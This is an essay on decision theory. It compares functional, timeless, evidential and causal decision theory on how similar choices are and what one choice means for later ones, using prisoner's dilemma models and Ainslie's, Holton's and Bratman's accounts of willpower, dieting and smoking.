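One of Schwarz's examples led to a dispute of this kind. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. A commenter objected that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's own existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the man has reason to believe the choices were the same. Yudkowsky and Soares had not supplied a test of sameness, so Schwarz and the commenter had no agreed test to appeal to.

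In June 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the debate with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which concentrates on agents who are similar but not identical, such as two brothers. FDT has to determine whether one brother's function would have a different output if the other's did. The and answer could depend on how strongly their choices correlate, but then genes and lesions would count too, and defenders of FDT want to exclude them. They need a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant traits, such as whether the brothers make similar jokes, but isn't just the correlation between their choices. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is one. The same difficulty arises for a dieter choosing on Monday and Tuesday. Her choices correlate partly because she has the same appetite on both days, and TDT requires her to exclude that part of the correlation.

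The same post describes a paradox about two players who are psychologically identical until they face a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player defects. If the first player also defects, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. But if she cooperates, they turn out to be running different algorithms, which is a reason to defect. So whether the choices are analogous depends on what she chooses. Mowshowitz's walk home has the same structure, because refusing the knots made that day unlike the others.

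### Replies that let similarity come in degrees

Demski replied to MacAskill in comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He agreed that deciding when two processes run the same computation is a big challenge for FDT, but argued that others need an answer too, because anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computation a brain performs already assumes that there is a fact about this. He also suggested that judgments about what would follow from a different output might be subjective, as many statisticians think probabilities are. The first reply will not persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind, and the second would let a dieter choose for herself which desserts count as analogous.

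Demski's reply about tiny differences is more promising. He correctly points out that every theory that compares expected values has tipping points. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a very small change can reverse the recommendation. But in his example the two acts are almost equally good at the tipping point, so the agent loses little by taking the worse one. In MacAskill's series, the value of taking one box appears to jump from almost nothing to a million dollars. Demski's reply therefore succeeds only if dependence between choices can weaken gradually.

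MacAskill imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Demski supposes that a Scottish player takes both boxes for a reason connected with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she took one box instead, those 10% might do so too, but the rest would not. Her choice would then be tied to the choices of only some Scots, and a shift of a tenth might be too small to change the prediction.

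*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog posted a few days later, turns this idea into a procedure. It drops the question of whether two algorithms are really the same and asks whether anyone can construct a mapping between them. If f is the agent's own procedure and g is some other process, she looks for a relabeling φ of inputs and outputs such that g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)). In words, relabeling the input and then running g gives the same result as running f and then relabeling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes the minus sign, so the two count as equivalent whatever people in the foreign country mean by the sign. The agent then decides in four steps:

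1. She works out what a follower of CDT would do and how much it is worth.
2. She searches for mappings between her own decision process and other parts of the world that are likely to be correct.
3. For each mapping, she finds the policy with the highest expected utility, supposing that with probability p the other process responds as the mapping implies, and that otherwise it ignores her.
4. She adopts the best such policy if it beats the CDT option, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

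The mapping between two decision processes can be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to an insultingly low offer and have nothing else in common. To test a proposed mapping, the agent gives both processes a wide range of inputs and tries hard to find one for which their outputs don't correspond. If she finds none, she provisionally treats the processes as equivalent over the range she has tested. The US economy doesn't count as analogous because nobody has found a mapping to it that a person could use.

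A careful dieter would look through the last few months for evenings when she chose differently and draw the boundary there. The hard part is the search, which the post concedes can be arbitrarily complex, so two people with the same habits might reach different conclusions. A record of past choices also doesn't show why the choices agree. To tell whether they come from shared reasoning or a shared appetite, she would have to change how she reasons and see whether the other choices change too.

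That distinction bears on an objection from Bentham's Bulldog that the new procedure does not answer. Suppose one predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes, while another simulates the player and makes exactly the same predictions, including the same errors. FDT and the pragmatic version recommend taking both boxes when the predictor uses the gene and one box when it uses the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that the method cannot matter if the predictions always match. A defender can answer that they match only while nobody changes how the player thinks. If a friend persuaded her to take one box, an accurate simulation would include the persuasion, but her genes would stay the same. For the two predictions to match even then, the gene would have to change with her reasoning, which ordinary genes do not do.

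The pragmatic version's advice can switch more than once as the predictor and the player become more sophisticated. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who knows only the player's nationality, and one box against a predictor who simulates her. A player clever enough to tell whether she was in the simulation would take one box there and both in reality. But each mapping has a probability, so as tiny differences raise doubt about a mapping, the value of relying on it falls gradually.

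*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) treats the theory as one about commitment because the argument over intuitions has reached an impasse. Someone who makes a commitment can stipulate which situations it covers. This solves the similarity problem for resolutions, though people may be tempted to reinterpret them later. The strong reading, however, is a prediction, and a person cannot make a prediction true by choosing which situations it covers.

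### A partner who is only partly similar

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much similarity a person needs before it should change her choice. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* used these payoffs, given here for the player whose choices are in the rows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a follower of CDT defects. An exact copy with the same input makes the same choice, so the only possible results against it are 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A follower of TDT therefore cooperates.

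Now suppose that the other player is merely similar, and makes the same choice as she does with probability p, whichever choice that is. If she cooperates, her expected payoff is 5p. If she defects, she gets 1 when the other player matches her and 6 when he doesn't, so her expected payoff is p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 0.6. At 0.7 she can expect 3.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. At 0.59 the figures are 2.95 and 3.05. The advice switches at 0.6, but the expected payoffs are almost equal near that point, so a tiny difference in similarity makes only a tiny difference to how much she can expect to gain or lose by her choice.

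Cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate when she does, which a high rate of matching does not guarantee. If he cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what anyone else does, he matches a cooperator nine times in ten, but she can expect 4.5 if she cooperates and 5.5 if she defects. Let a be the probability that he cooperates if she cooperates, and b the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + 5b, so cooperating is better when a − b is greater than 0.2. If he is equally likely to match either choice, the threshold is a matching rate of 0.6, where a is 0.6 and b is 0.4.

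A follower of EDT counts any evidence that contributes to this difference, including a shared upbringing, while a follower of TDT counts only what comes from shared reasoning. Suppose that the other player uses the same reasoning as she does with probability q, and otherwise decides independently. The difference is then q, so a one-in-four chance of shared reasoning is enough for her to cooperate.

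Games like this one may be the most realistic setting for the dispute. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, examined proposed real-life versions of Newcomb's problem and accepted only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One of Mowshowitz's readers saw the same structure in dieting. Because of hyperbolic discounting, the person at the pizza shop today and the person there tomorrow want different things. Each prefers both abstaining to both eating, but would most like to eat while the other abstains. With the payoffs in the table, today's dieter would have reason to abstain if tomorrow's were more than 20 percentage points likelier to abstain when she does than when she doesn't, though the strong reading requires a difference of 100 points.

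The calculation also has the awkward consequence that programs seem to do better by being dissimilar from others. The commenter who supplied the payoffs imagined TDT programs that are equally likely to face another TDT program or a CDT program. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to them and defecting 1, so they cooperate, and a CDT program that meets one of them gets 6. Yudkowsky replied that members of a small group whose choices are correlated might do better by defecting, because their choice only slightly changes the odds of facing a defector. With these payoffs, defecting is better when the group makes up less than a fifth of the possible opponents. But he doubted that anyone could join a small group on purpose, because everyone who reasoned the same way would try to join it too.

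Game theorists have studied partial similarity without relying on TDT. In an early line of work, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, and the programs cooperate if their code is identical. Adding one redundant line to one program ends the cooperation, which is an extreme case of MacAskill's worry about tiny differences. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using programs that look for proofs about what the other program will do. These can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

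Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that receive only one number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. In the paper's simplest example, each player picks a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players pick a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

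With the payoffs above, neither player gains by departing from this. Suppose one of them lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so her agent defects 20% of the time, which raises her average payoff by 0.2. But the other agent also registers the gap and defects 10% of the time, which lowers her average payoff by 0.5. She ends up with 4.7 instead of 5. A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning, because changing her threshold changes the number the other agent receives. The result shows that partial similarity can support cooperation when agents can detect it, but not that one choice settles another when agents can't detect the similarity.

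The signal does not guarantee cooperation either. Two players who never cooperate are also in equilibrium, and in experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, randomly initialized agents that learned by responding to each other generally ended up defecting. Agents that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models vary drastically in how they handle information about their similarity to another agent.

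The measure of similarity matters a great deal. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure, players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. This includes lopsided outcomes in which one player always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time. To rule these out, they had to restrict the measure, for example by requiring that no policy count as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it. Under a few such conditions, symmetric games like this one have only one equilibrium in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse, and it gives both the same payoff.

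## The objection that one choice does not cause the others

Suppose a dieter has worked out which of her choices are analogous, and has good evidence that she makes the same choice in all of them. A critic can accept this and still say that she should weigh tonight's garlic knots as one night's knots. Tonight's purchase and next month's may both come from her appetite, but the first does not produce the second. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

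1. When a person weighs an act, she should count only what the act brings about.
2. Eating tonight's knots does not bring about the later purchases, because she will choose afresh each time.
3. So when she weighs tonight's knots, she should leave the later ones out.

Even if this argument is sound, the strong reading could be true as a prediction, because the argument concerns only the rule of evaluation.

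The first premise is the principle behind CDT. The chewing-gum case shows its appeal, since someone who abstains harms herself for the sake of good news. Followers of EDT reject the premise, and followers of TDT reject it only where two choices depend on the same reasoning.

The second premise relies on the idea that she will choose afresh next week, but tonight's choice can change what she will then want, remember and expect, and so affect what she chooses. A smoker who accepts a cigarette today may have a stronger craving tomorrow, and CDT counts that effect. The critic can safely say only that tonight's choice does not settle the later ones, so she should not count the later knots in full, but she may still have to count some of them.

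Someone might defend the premise by saying that a person should not try to predict her own later choices at all, but should see each one as hers to make and ask only what the right choice would be. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes this view but says that it seems to go too far, because people who know that they procrastinate or lose their tempers often have to predict when they will do so in order to manage themselves responsibly. *Prediction and Decision* also opposes the idea, inherited from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. In its example, Professor Procrastinate predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write, and he would be foolish to ignore that prediction if an editor asked him for the review. A dieter may likewise predict what she will do next month, but she still needs to know whether tonight's choice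 affects it.

### What one cigarette would have to settle

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a smoker who wants to give up for good soon but who, just before each cigarette, would rather smoke it than resist. It seems to her that she can smoke this one and still give up soon. If she acts on her strongest desire each time, she will always put off giving up until after the next cigarette. Two further beliefs would give her a reason to resist now:

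- Effective: if she resists this cigarette, she will give up smoking for good.
- Necessary: if she does not resist it, she will not give up smoking for good.

She needs both. Without Effective, she has no reason to think resisting will achieve anything, and without Necessary, she can smoke this cigarette and quit later.

If all her later cigarettes count as analogous, the strong reading implies that she will resist them all if she resists this one and smoke them all if she smokes this one. It therefore implies both conditionals, and evidence against either is evidence against it. But even proof of both conditionals would not establish the strong reading. For example, a smoker who gives in today and afterward smokes only on Saturdays has not given up, so Necessary is true of her, but the strong reading is false.

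Holton considers how a smoker might come to believe Effective and Necessary. If she feared that she could never resist a cigarette, resisting one would show her that the fear was groundless. She might also be unwilling to waste the suffering she had already endured. Those are grounds for Effective, but Necessary is harder to justify. Holton suggests that it rests on now-or-never thinking. The smoker has picked an arbitrary day to stop, yet she thinks that if she breaks this resolution she will never be able to keep another like it. She may even think that a failure would weaken her resolutions about other things.

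He doubts that a reasonable person would believe either conditional. Against Effective, he points out that resolutions seem to get harder to keep for at least the first few weeks, so refusing the first cigarette is easy and is weak evidence that she will refuse the fortieth. Against Necessary, he points out that many people quit only after several attempts. A smoker who quits on her fifth attempt is a counterexample, because she gave in during the first four and still quit in the end. If she refused a few cigarettes during a failed attempt, those refusals were poor evidence that the attempt would last. Both conditionals could be weakened to claims about what is likely, which would be a version of the weak reading. A large enough difference in likelihood would still give her a reason to resist.

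Holton's main objection is that explaining resistance through these beliefs misdescribes what resisting is like. If the beliefs were the whole explanation, a smoker who kept her resolution would simply be acting on her stronger desire, but people usually experience a struggle. Their pulse and blood pressure rise when they resist their inclinations. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty. If he is right, a smoker could resist without believing either conditional. Strong willpower would also help explain why someone who refuses once tends to refuse again, even if no refusal causes the others.

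### Today's choice as a test case

The approach behind the two conditionals comes from George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control. His theory starts from hyperbolic discounting. In the usual formula, a delayed reward is worth its undelayed value divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per year, $200 in three years is worth only $50, which is less than $100 now. But $100 in six years is worth about $14, and $200 in nine years is worth $20. Hundreds of people have told Ainslie that they prefer the $100 in the first pair and the $200 in the second, though the amounts in each pair are three years apart.

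A person whose preferences shift like this cannot rely on her plans, so she has to guess how she will respond to the next temptation. Ainslie and Monterosso argue in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that her best guide is what she does with a similar temptation now, so each choice becomes a test case for later ones. If she eats a snack, she will expect to eat more snacks and gain weight, and this expectation gives her a reason to refuse. Ainslie thinks of her successive selves as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who cooperate by refusing.

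Ainslie illustrates this with a game for a lecture audience in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007). He goes along the rows from the front, and each person in turn says "cooperate" or "defect". If she cooperates, he gives everyone in the room, including her, a dime. If she defects, he gives a dollar to her alone. He will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played, and he asks everyone to care only about their own total.

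With twenty players, each gets $2 if all cooperate and $1 if all defect. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, and she gets back 10 cents for every later player who cooperates because she did, so she comes out ahead only if she causes at least ten later players to cooperate. If many players in a row have taken the dollar, her cooperating is unlikely to reverse the trend, so she may as well take the dollar too. If they have cooperated, she has reason to worry that taking the dollar would end the run. Ainslie writes that she has an incentive to give up a sure dollar only if she thinks her choice is both necessary and sufficient to make later players cooperate. These two conditions are Holton's two conditionals, but she needs less than that, since it would be enough for her choice to make ten more of thirty later players cooperate.

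Each player in this game makes a new choice. No one has a reason to punish an earlier player, because that player will not play again, but everyone hears the earlier choices and forms expectations from them. A player can therefore affect later choices without settling any of them, so the reason given in the objection's second premise fails. It may also fail for a dieter, depending on whether she takes her own past choices into account as the players do with earlier players' choices.

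The game cannot show that she does, because the social situation greatly affected how people played when Ainslie ran it with lecture audiences and residents of drug rehabilitation programs. Players often told him so afterward. He also cites an experiment with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players received false reports about their partners. A false report of defection disrupted a pattern of cooperation more, and for longer, than a false report of cooperation disrupted a pattern of defection. If a person's dealings with herself are similar, a lapse does more harm than a success does good, and Necessary is closer to the truth than Effective.

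*The will* (2005), a commentary on Ainslie's work, agrees that the force of a commitment depends partly on what a present action predicts, but finds the picture of competing selves or interests unconvincing. The claim about prediction does not depend on that picture, because it requires only a person who watches what she does and adjusts her expectations.

### A sign of later choices or a cause of them

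The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to Ainslie's theory in his essay "Planning and Temptation". Palma (2000), in a review of *Faces of Intention*, the collection that contains the essay, illustrates the problem with the example of a pianist who knows that wine at dinner will spoil her playing that night. Beforehand she prefers playing well, but at dinner she drinks. If she thinks one evening's choice is a good predictor of the others, she seems to have a reason to abstain on the first evening. Bratman compares this to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the choice is evidence about whether the money is there but does not affect it. He argues that Ainslie must show that abstaining on the first day is "not merely evidence of an underlying tendency to make similar choices" but also a cause of those choices.

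A simple model shows why he asks for this. Suppose that the pianist is either steady, and abstains on nine evenings in ten, or weak, and abstains on one in ten. She thinks these equally likely, and whichever she is, what she does on one evening has no effect on the next. If she abstains tonight, she should become 90% sure that she is steady, and put her chance of abstaining tomorrow at 82%. If she drinks tonight, she should put it at 18%. A friend betting on tomorrow would be right to use these figures. But her temperament has already set the real chance at either 90% or 10%, and nothing she does tonight will change it.

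A follower of EDT would count the difference of 64 percentage points in favor of abstaining. A follower of CDT would ignore it, and so would a follower of TDT, because the pianist's temperament causally precedes her reasoning. Bratman's demand is therefore fair in this case. Tonight's choice predicts tomorrow's, but it does not follow that she can improve tomorrow by choosing well tonight. Anyone who uses Ainslie's theory to tell her to abstain needs a further argument.

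### What she already knows about herself

Even a follower of EDT would ignore the difference if the pianist knew her own temperament. If she knows she is steady, her chance of abstaining tomorrow is 90% whether or not she drinks tonight. Tonight's choice is then no evidence about tomorrow's, because her knowledge of her temperament screens it off.

Defenders of EDT use the same idea to explain why their theory does not imply that people should avoid chewing gum. A gene that makes people chew presumably does so by giving them an urge, or "tickle", that they notice before they act. Once someone notices the urge, chewing gives her no further evidence that she has the gene. This is called the tickle defence. By applying it to habits, the critic can make the objection without assuming CDT. If a dieter knows her dispositions, eating knots tonight neither causes her to eat more later nor gives her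 evidence that she will, so even a follower of EDT should count only tonight's.

Few people know themselves that well, and partial self-knowledge screens off only part of the evidence. If the pianist is at first 90% sure that she is steady, her estimate for tomorrow is 89% if she abstains tonight and 50% if she drinks. Because she already expected to abstain, doing so changes her estimate little, while drinking lowers it sharply. If she is at first 99% sure, the estimates are about 90% and 83%, so the difference has fallen from 64 points to less than seven.

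Ainslie has some unpublished evidence that people are closer to the ignorant end of this range. In intensive interviews, he asked people trying to break a bad habit whether giving in today would make it harder to resist tomorrow. They were almost as likely to answer no as yes. He uses this result to show how little people notice about their own willpower. Someone who knows so little may have to learn how well she can resist by trying, because she can feel a craving before she acts but doesn't necessarily know how well she will be able to resist it.

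A person might also know all her dispositions without knowing what she will conclude, like the engineer who inspected both calculators but had not done the multiplication. When she finishes deliberating, she learns from her conclusion what the same reasoning would produce elsewhere. Knowing her dispositions does not remove this link, which is the one TDT counts.

### What "as though" means in TDT

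A follower of TDT can answer the objection without claiming that one choice causes another, because Yudkowsky asks her only to choose as though she controlled the result of a computation. If two calculators compute 123 × 456, anyone who imagines a different answer has to imagine both displays changing, though neither calculator affects the other. A follower of TDT treats her own conclusion the same way. She can agree that tonight's choice does not cause next month's, but reject the premise that only a choice's effects matter in deciding what to choose.

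A critic may reply that 123 × 456 could not have had a different answer, so nobody can bring anything about through it. But someone still deliberating does not know which conclusion she will reach, and she has to ask what would follow from each. Whether she "brings about" what follows is partly a matter of wording. If the phrase applies, she can accept the objection's first premise and reject the second, and she will still choose the same acts.

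It matters more whether the later choice depends on the same computation. A reliable prediction in Newcomb's problem does, but a dieter's choice at dinner next month may not. If it does not, the dieter cannot use TDT to answer the objection.

### Self-prediction as a cause

In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) argues instead that tonight's choice does affect the later ones. His example is a dieter who eats a piece of chocolate. The chocolate adds no weight that she could detect, but seeing that she has eaten it lowers her expectation that she will stick to her diet, so she has less to lose the next time she is tempted.

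Suppose that at the moment of temptation, sticking to the diet for good is worth 100 to her and the chocolate is worth 10. At first she thinks she has a 60% chance of sticking to the diet if she refuses and a 30% chance if she eats. Eating would lower the diet's expected value by 30, which is more than the chocolate is worth, so she refuses. After a few lapses, she puts the two chances at 8% and 5%. Eating now lowers the expected value by only 3, so she eats, even though her liking for chocolate and her concern about her weight haven't changed.

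If people work like this, Ainslie has given Bratman the causal link he asked for. Tonight's choice changes an expectation, which changes later choices, so a follower of CDT can count those changes as effects of choosing tonight. But she should estimate their size accurately. The dieter who thinks a refusal doubles her chances has a good reason to refuse only if her estimate is roughly right.

Her beliefs can also affect the size. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that the more explicitly a person sees a choice as predicting a whole category of later ones, the better it will predict them, because she learns more from a deliberate test case than from a whim. So someone who believed the strong reading might make it truer of herself. But the same belief would make a lapse more damaging. As Ainslie puts it, a person who knows she is a drunkard sees no point in trying to have one sober day.

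Ainslie extends the idea to a choice that seems to be a one-off, adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A mediocre film actor has to look terrified in a scene just before a toboggan run. A stuntman could do the run, but the actor cannot fake fear, so he decides to do it himself. He could back out once the scene is finished, but if he expects to, he won't be frightened during the scene. Ainslie's solution is that the actor stakes his credibility with himself. If he backs out, he will find it harder to believe himself the next time he resolves to do something frightening, even though this scene will never be shot again.

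The solution works only if the actor later counts the toboggan run as relevant. Ainslie allows that the actor might dismiss it as a special case because films are unusual. A dieter can likewise treat a birthday as an exception. She can also forget her earlier choice or draw no conclusion from it. An influence that depends on memory and interpretation may be strong, but it does not guarantee the later choice, so it supports only the weak reading.

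Self-knowledge also limits Ainslie's mechanism. If the dieter is already certain of her dispositions and nothing she does tonight will change her mind, tonight's choice cannot affect later ones by changing what she expects, though it could still affect them in other ways, such as by strengthening a craving. The mechanism works best on someone who is unsure whether she can keep her resolution, as most people who have just made one presumably are.

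There is little direct evidence for the mechanism. In one experiment, students chose larger, later rewards more often when experimenters suggested to them that their present choices might indicate their future ones. Ainslie calls this result suggestive but not proof. He thinks controlled experiments can reveal only a little about the process, because each choice changes the expectations that shape the next, and experimenters cannot control this feedback with outside rewards. He therefore relies on thought experiments, the simplest of which concerns a smoker and an angel.

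### Monterosso's problem

In this thought experiment, named after Ainslie's colleague John Monterosso, a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that whether or not she smokes it, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on. She seems to have no reason to resist, because the effort would be pointless. Suppose instead the angel tells her that whatever she does now, she will never smoke again after today. She again seems to have no reason to resist, because the cigarette would be harmless. When Ainslie asks lecture audiences whether she has any incentive to turn down the cigarette, they answer with an emphatic no in both cases.

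| | She will smoke from tomorrow on | She will never smoke after today |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke today | Today's pleasure, and the harm of years of smoking | Today's pleasure |
| Resist today | The harm of years of smoking | Neither |

In each column, smoking gives her today's pleasure with almost no extra downside. This is a good argument for smoking because the angel has told her that today's cigarette won't affect which column she ends up in. Without an angel, the cigarette might affect it. A smoker who then used the same table to argue that she may as well have this one, since she will either go on smoking or not, would be making the same mistake as a student who sees no point in studying because he will either pass or fail.

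The audiences' answers therefore support the conclusion that the reason to resist an act depends on some link between it and later acts, but only when the act does almost no harm by itself. If an angel told the pianist that all her later dinners were already decided, she would still have a reason to refuse the wine, because it would spoil tonight's concert.

Ainslie and Monterosso conclude, more specifically, that today's choice must matter as a precedent and not through its physical effects on later choices. But the angel's announcement rules out those effects too. Even if nicotine today would normally strengthen tomorrow's craving, it will no longer change how much she smokes. Her reason to resist would disappear whether it had come from nicotine or from precedent, so the thought experiment cannot show which matters in ordinary life.

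The angel example can't decide between cause and evidence either, because the angel removes both. Her later smoking does not depend on what she does today, and since she already knows how much she will smoke, she learns nothing about it from today's choice. To separate the two, suppose the angel tells her only that her later smoking is already decided and that nothing she does today will change it, without saying whether she will smoke. He adds that, among the smokers he has visited, almost none of those who resisted on the day of his visit ever smoked again. A follower of CDT would smoke. A follower of EDT would resist, unless she already knew enough about herself that resisting would give her no further evidence about her later smoking. A follower of TDT would choose based on how the angel could tell. She would resist if he had worked out what she would conclude today and decided her later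 smoking accordingly, and smoke if he had only looked at her genes.

### Ainslie's reading of Newcomb's problem

The silent angel has set the smoker a version of Newcomb's problem. When the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave Newcomb's problem to students, they had the familiar intuition in favor of taking one box. Shafir and Tversky interpreted this as magical thinking, in which people treat a sign that the money is in the box as if it put the money there. Ainslie suggests instead that people want to take one box because they treat the strange problem like one they know well.

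Resisting temptation can be described as a version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box holds everything a person expects to gain by resisting her greatest temptation over time, and the transparent box holds the pleasure of giving in just this once. The person herself is the predictor, and she predicts from her own record. If she usually gives in, she expects no long-run reward, so the opaque box is empty and she has no motive to resist. If she usually resists, she expects the reward, so the box is full and she has a great deal to lose by giving in.

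But this familiar problem differs from Newcomb's at the point where the causal objection applies. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already left and the contents of the box cannot change. A dieter's expectations change with what she does, so by refusing food she helps to cause what corresponds to the full box. Ainslie acknowledges that what makes sense in a repeated game may not make sense in a single round, but replies that people rarely face a single round. His reading may explain why one-boxing feels right, but a follower of CDT could accept the explanation and still take both boxes. Arló-Costa (2005), in *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, examined how far Ainslie's theory can solve Newcomb's problem and compared it with other theories of choice that seem to explain changes of preference at least as well.

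A related worry is that a sign becomes unreliable when a person acts in order to produce it. Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) mention an experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they believed this indicated a strong heart. Holding out does nothing for the heart, and doing it to get good news makes the news unreliable. Holton thinks temptation is different. Someone who behaves generously in order to think of herself as an altruist may not be one, but someone who refrains from smoking in order to think of herself as able to refrain has in fact refrained.

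That is true of today's cigarette. But the word "effective" refers to all the later ones, and whether today's success is a good sign of those depends on whether the motive behind it will last. A smoker who resists because she wants to prove something to herself may feel next week that she has proved it. Ainslie makes a similar argument about Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save and looked for signs of it in their own conduct. If doing good for any reason is evidence of salvation, then doing good for the sake of the evidence is evidence too. This argument assumes that the reason for doing good doesn't matter, and nobody can take the same assumption for granted with smokers.

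### A reason that leaves the later choices out

Bratman accepts that people can have good reason to resist temptation, but looks for that reason elsewhere. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) discusses someone who likes wine with dinner and wants to work afterward. Her rule is to have one glass, because a second would ruin the evening's work. Each time she is offered a second glass, she briefly prefers to have it just this once.

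Bratman gives two arguments for keeping the rule. First, a general policy helps to organize her thought and action over time, while her preference for this glass is confined to the present, so the policy better represents where she stands. Second, she knows she would regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks a person's present judgment normally overrides an earlier plan, and he calls ignoring that judgment policy worship. He treats temptation differently because the person expects to regret giving in.

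Neither argument requires tonight's refusal to cause or predict any other refusal. Holton doubts that anticipated regret alone can explain why someone should keep a commitment. He gives the example of Yuri, who is in love with two women and vows commitment to whichever he is with. Yuri should settle on one of them. But if he is easily contented, he will not regret ending up with either woman, so anticipated regret gives him no reason to stand by either vow.

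Bratman's account fits the second glass of wine, which does noticeable harm the same evening. It is harder to apply to a single cigarette or an order of garlic knots. A smoker who knew that today's cigarette had no bearing on any later one would have very little to regret tomorrow. If she expects to regret it bitterly, that is probably because she thinks it will make her more likely to keep smoking.

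## The weak reading in numbers

The carry-over weight, w, measures how much more likely today's cigarette makes later ones. For any later occasion, w is the probability that the smoker will refuse then if she refuses now, minus the probability that she will refuse then if she accepts now. If she has a 70% chance of refusing tomorrow's cigarette after refusing today's, and a 60% chance after accepting it, w is 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, w is the same quantity as a − b, with tomorrow's smoker as the other player.

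To find out what refusing today is worth, she adds its own payoff to the payoffs of the later refusals, each multiplied by its weight:

V = u₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₀ is how much better off she is if she refuses today than if she accepts, and u₁ to uₙ are the same for the n later occasions. If she refuses today, she can expect u₀ plus each later payoff times her chance of refusing on that occasion. If she accepts, she doesn't get u₀, and her chances of refusing later are different. The formula is the difference between these two totals, which is u₀ plus, for each later occasion, the payoff times w, the difference between the two chances. This assumes that a refusal is worth the same however many others there are.

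The weight w is 1 only if she is certain to refuse later after refusing now, and certain to accept later after accepting now. This requires both Holton's Effective and Necessary, applied to each later cigarette separately. If w is 1 for every analogous choice, the strong reading is true, and she should count all the later cigarettes in full. If w is 0 for every analogous choice, today's choice makes no difference to the others, and V equals u₀.

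A negative weight means that choosing well now makes choosing well later less likely. One commenter under *TDT for Humans* pointed out that people may avoid repeating something that ended badly, so a beginner who strains her back at the gym may be less likely to return than if she had stayed at home. Weights can also change sign from one day to the next. For the person who has dessert whenever she had none the day before, w is −1 for tomorrow, 1 for the day after, and so on. Her choice on the first day of the year settles every later one, but having dessert that day only raises the year's total from 182 to 183.

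The weight affects what she should do only if today's choice and the later ones have payoffs of opposite sign. If every doughnut, including today's, has negative value to her, she will refuse at any weight w from 0 to 1. Hyperbolic discounting usually creates the conflict. Suppose today's doughnut is worth 2 to her because it is in front of her, while each of the year's 249 later ones, seen from today, is worth −0.05 on average. Eating today's is then worth 2 − 12.45w, so she should eat it only if w is below about 0.16.

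### If each choice changes the next

In the simplest causal model, every choice pulls the person a little toward making it again. Let p be the probability that she refuses on the next occasion, and let a be 1 if she does refuse and 0 if she doesn't. Her new probability is

p′ = (1 − α)p + αa

so p moves a fraction α of the way toward what she did. If p is 50% and α is 0.1, refusing raises p to 55% and accepting lowers it to 45%. The gap between these is α wherever p started, because p′ is (1 − α)p + α after a refusal and (1 − α)p after an acceptance.

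The gap also lasts. Someone at 55% has a 55% chance of going up to 59.5% and a 45% chance of going down to 49.5%, so her expected probability is still 55%. It therefore stays ten points higher on every later day than if she had accepted, and w equals α for all later choices as well as the next one.

Researchers use the same rule to describe habit strength. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, applied it to 1,152 doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore, who saw 66,049 alerts about patients' catheters. Each dismissed alert moved a doctor's habit strength toward 1, and any other response moved it toward 0. The researchers used assumed values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for α instead of estimating it.

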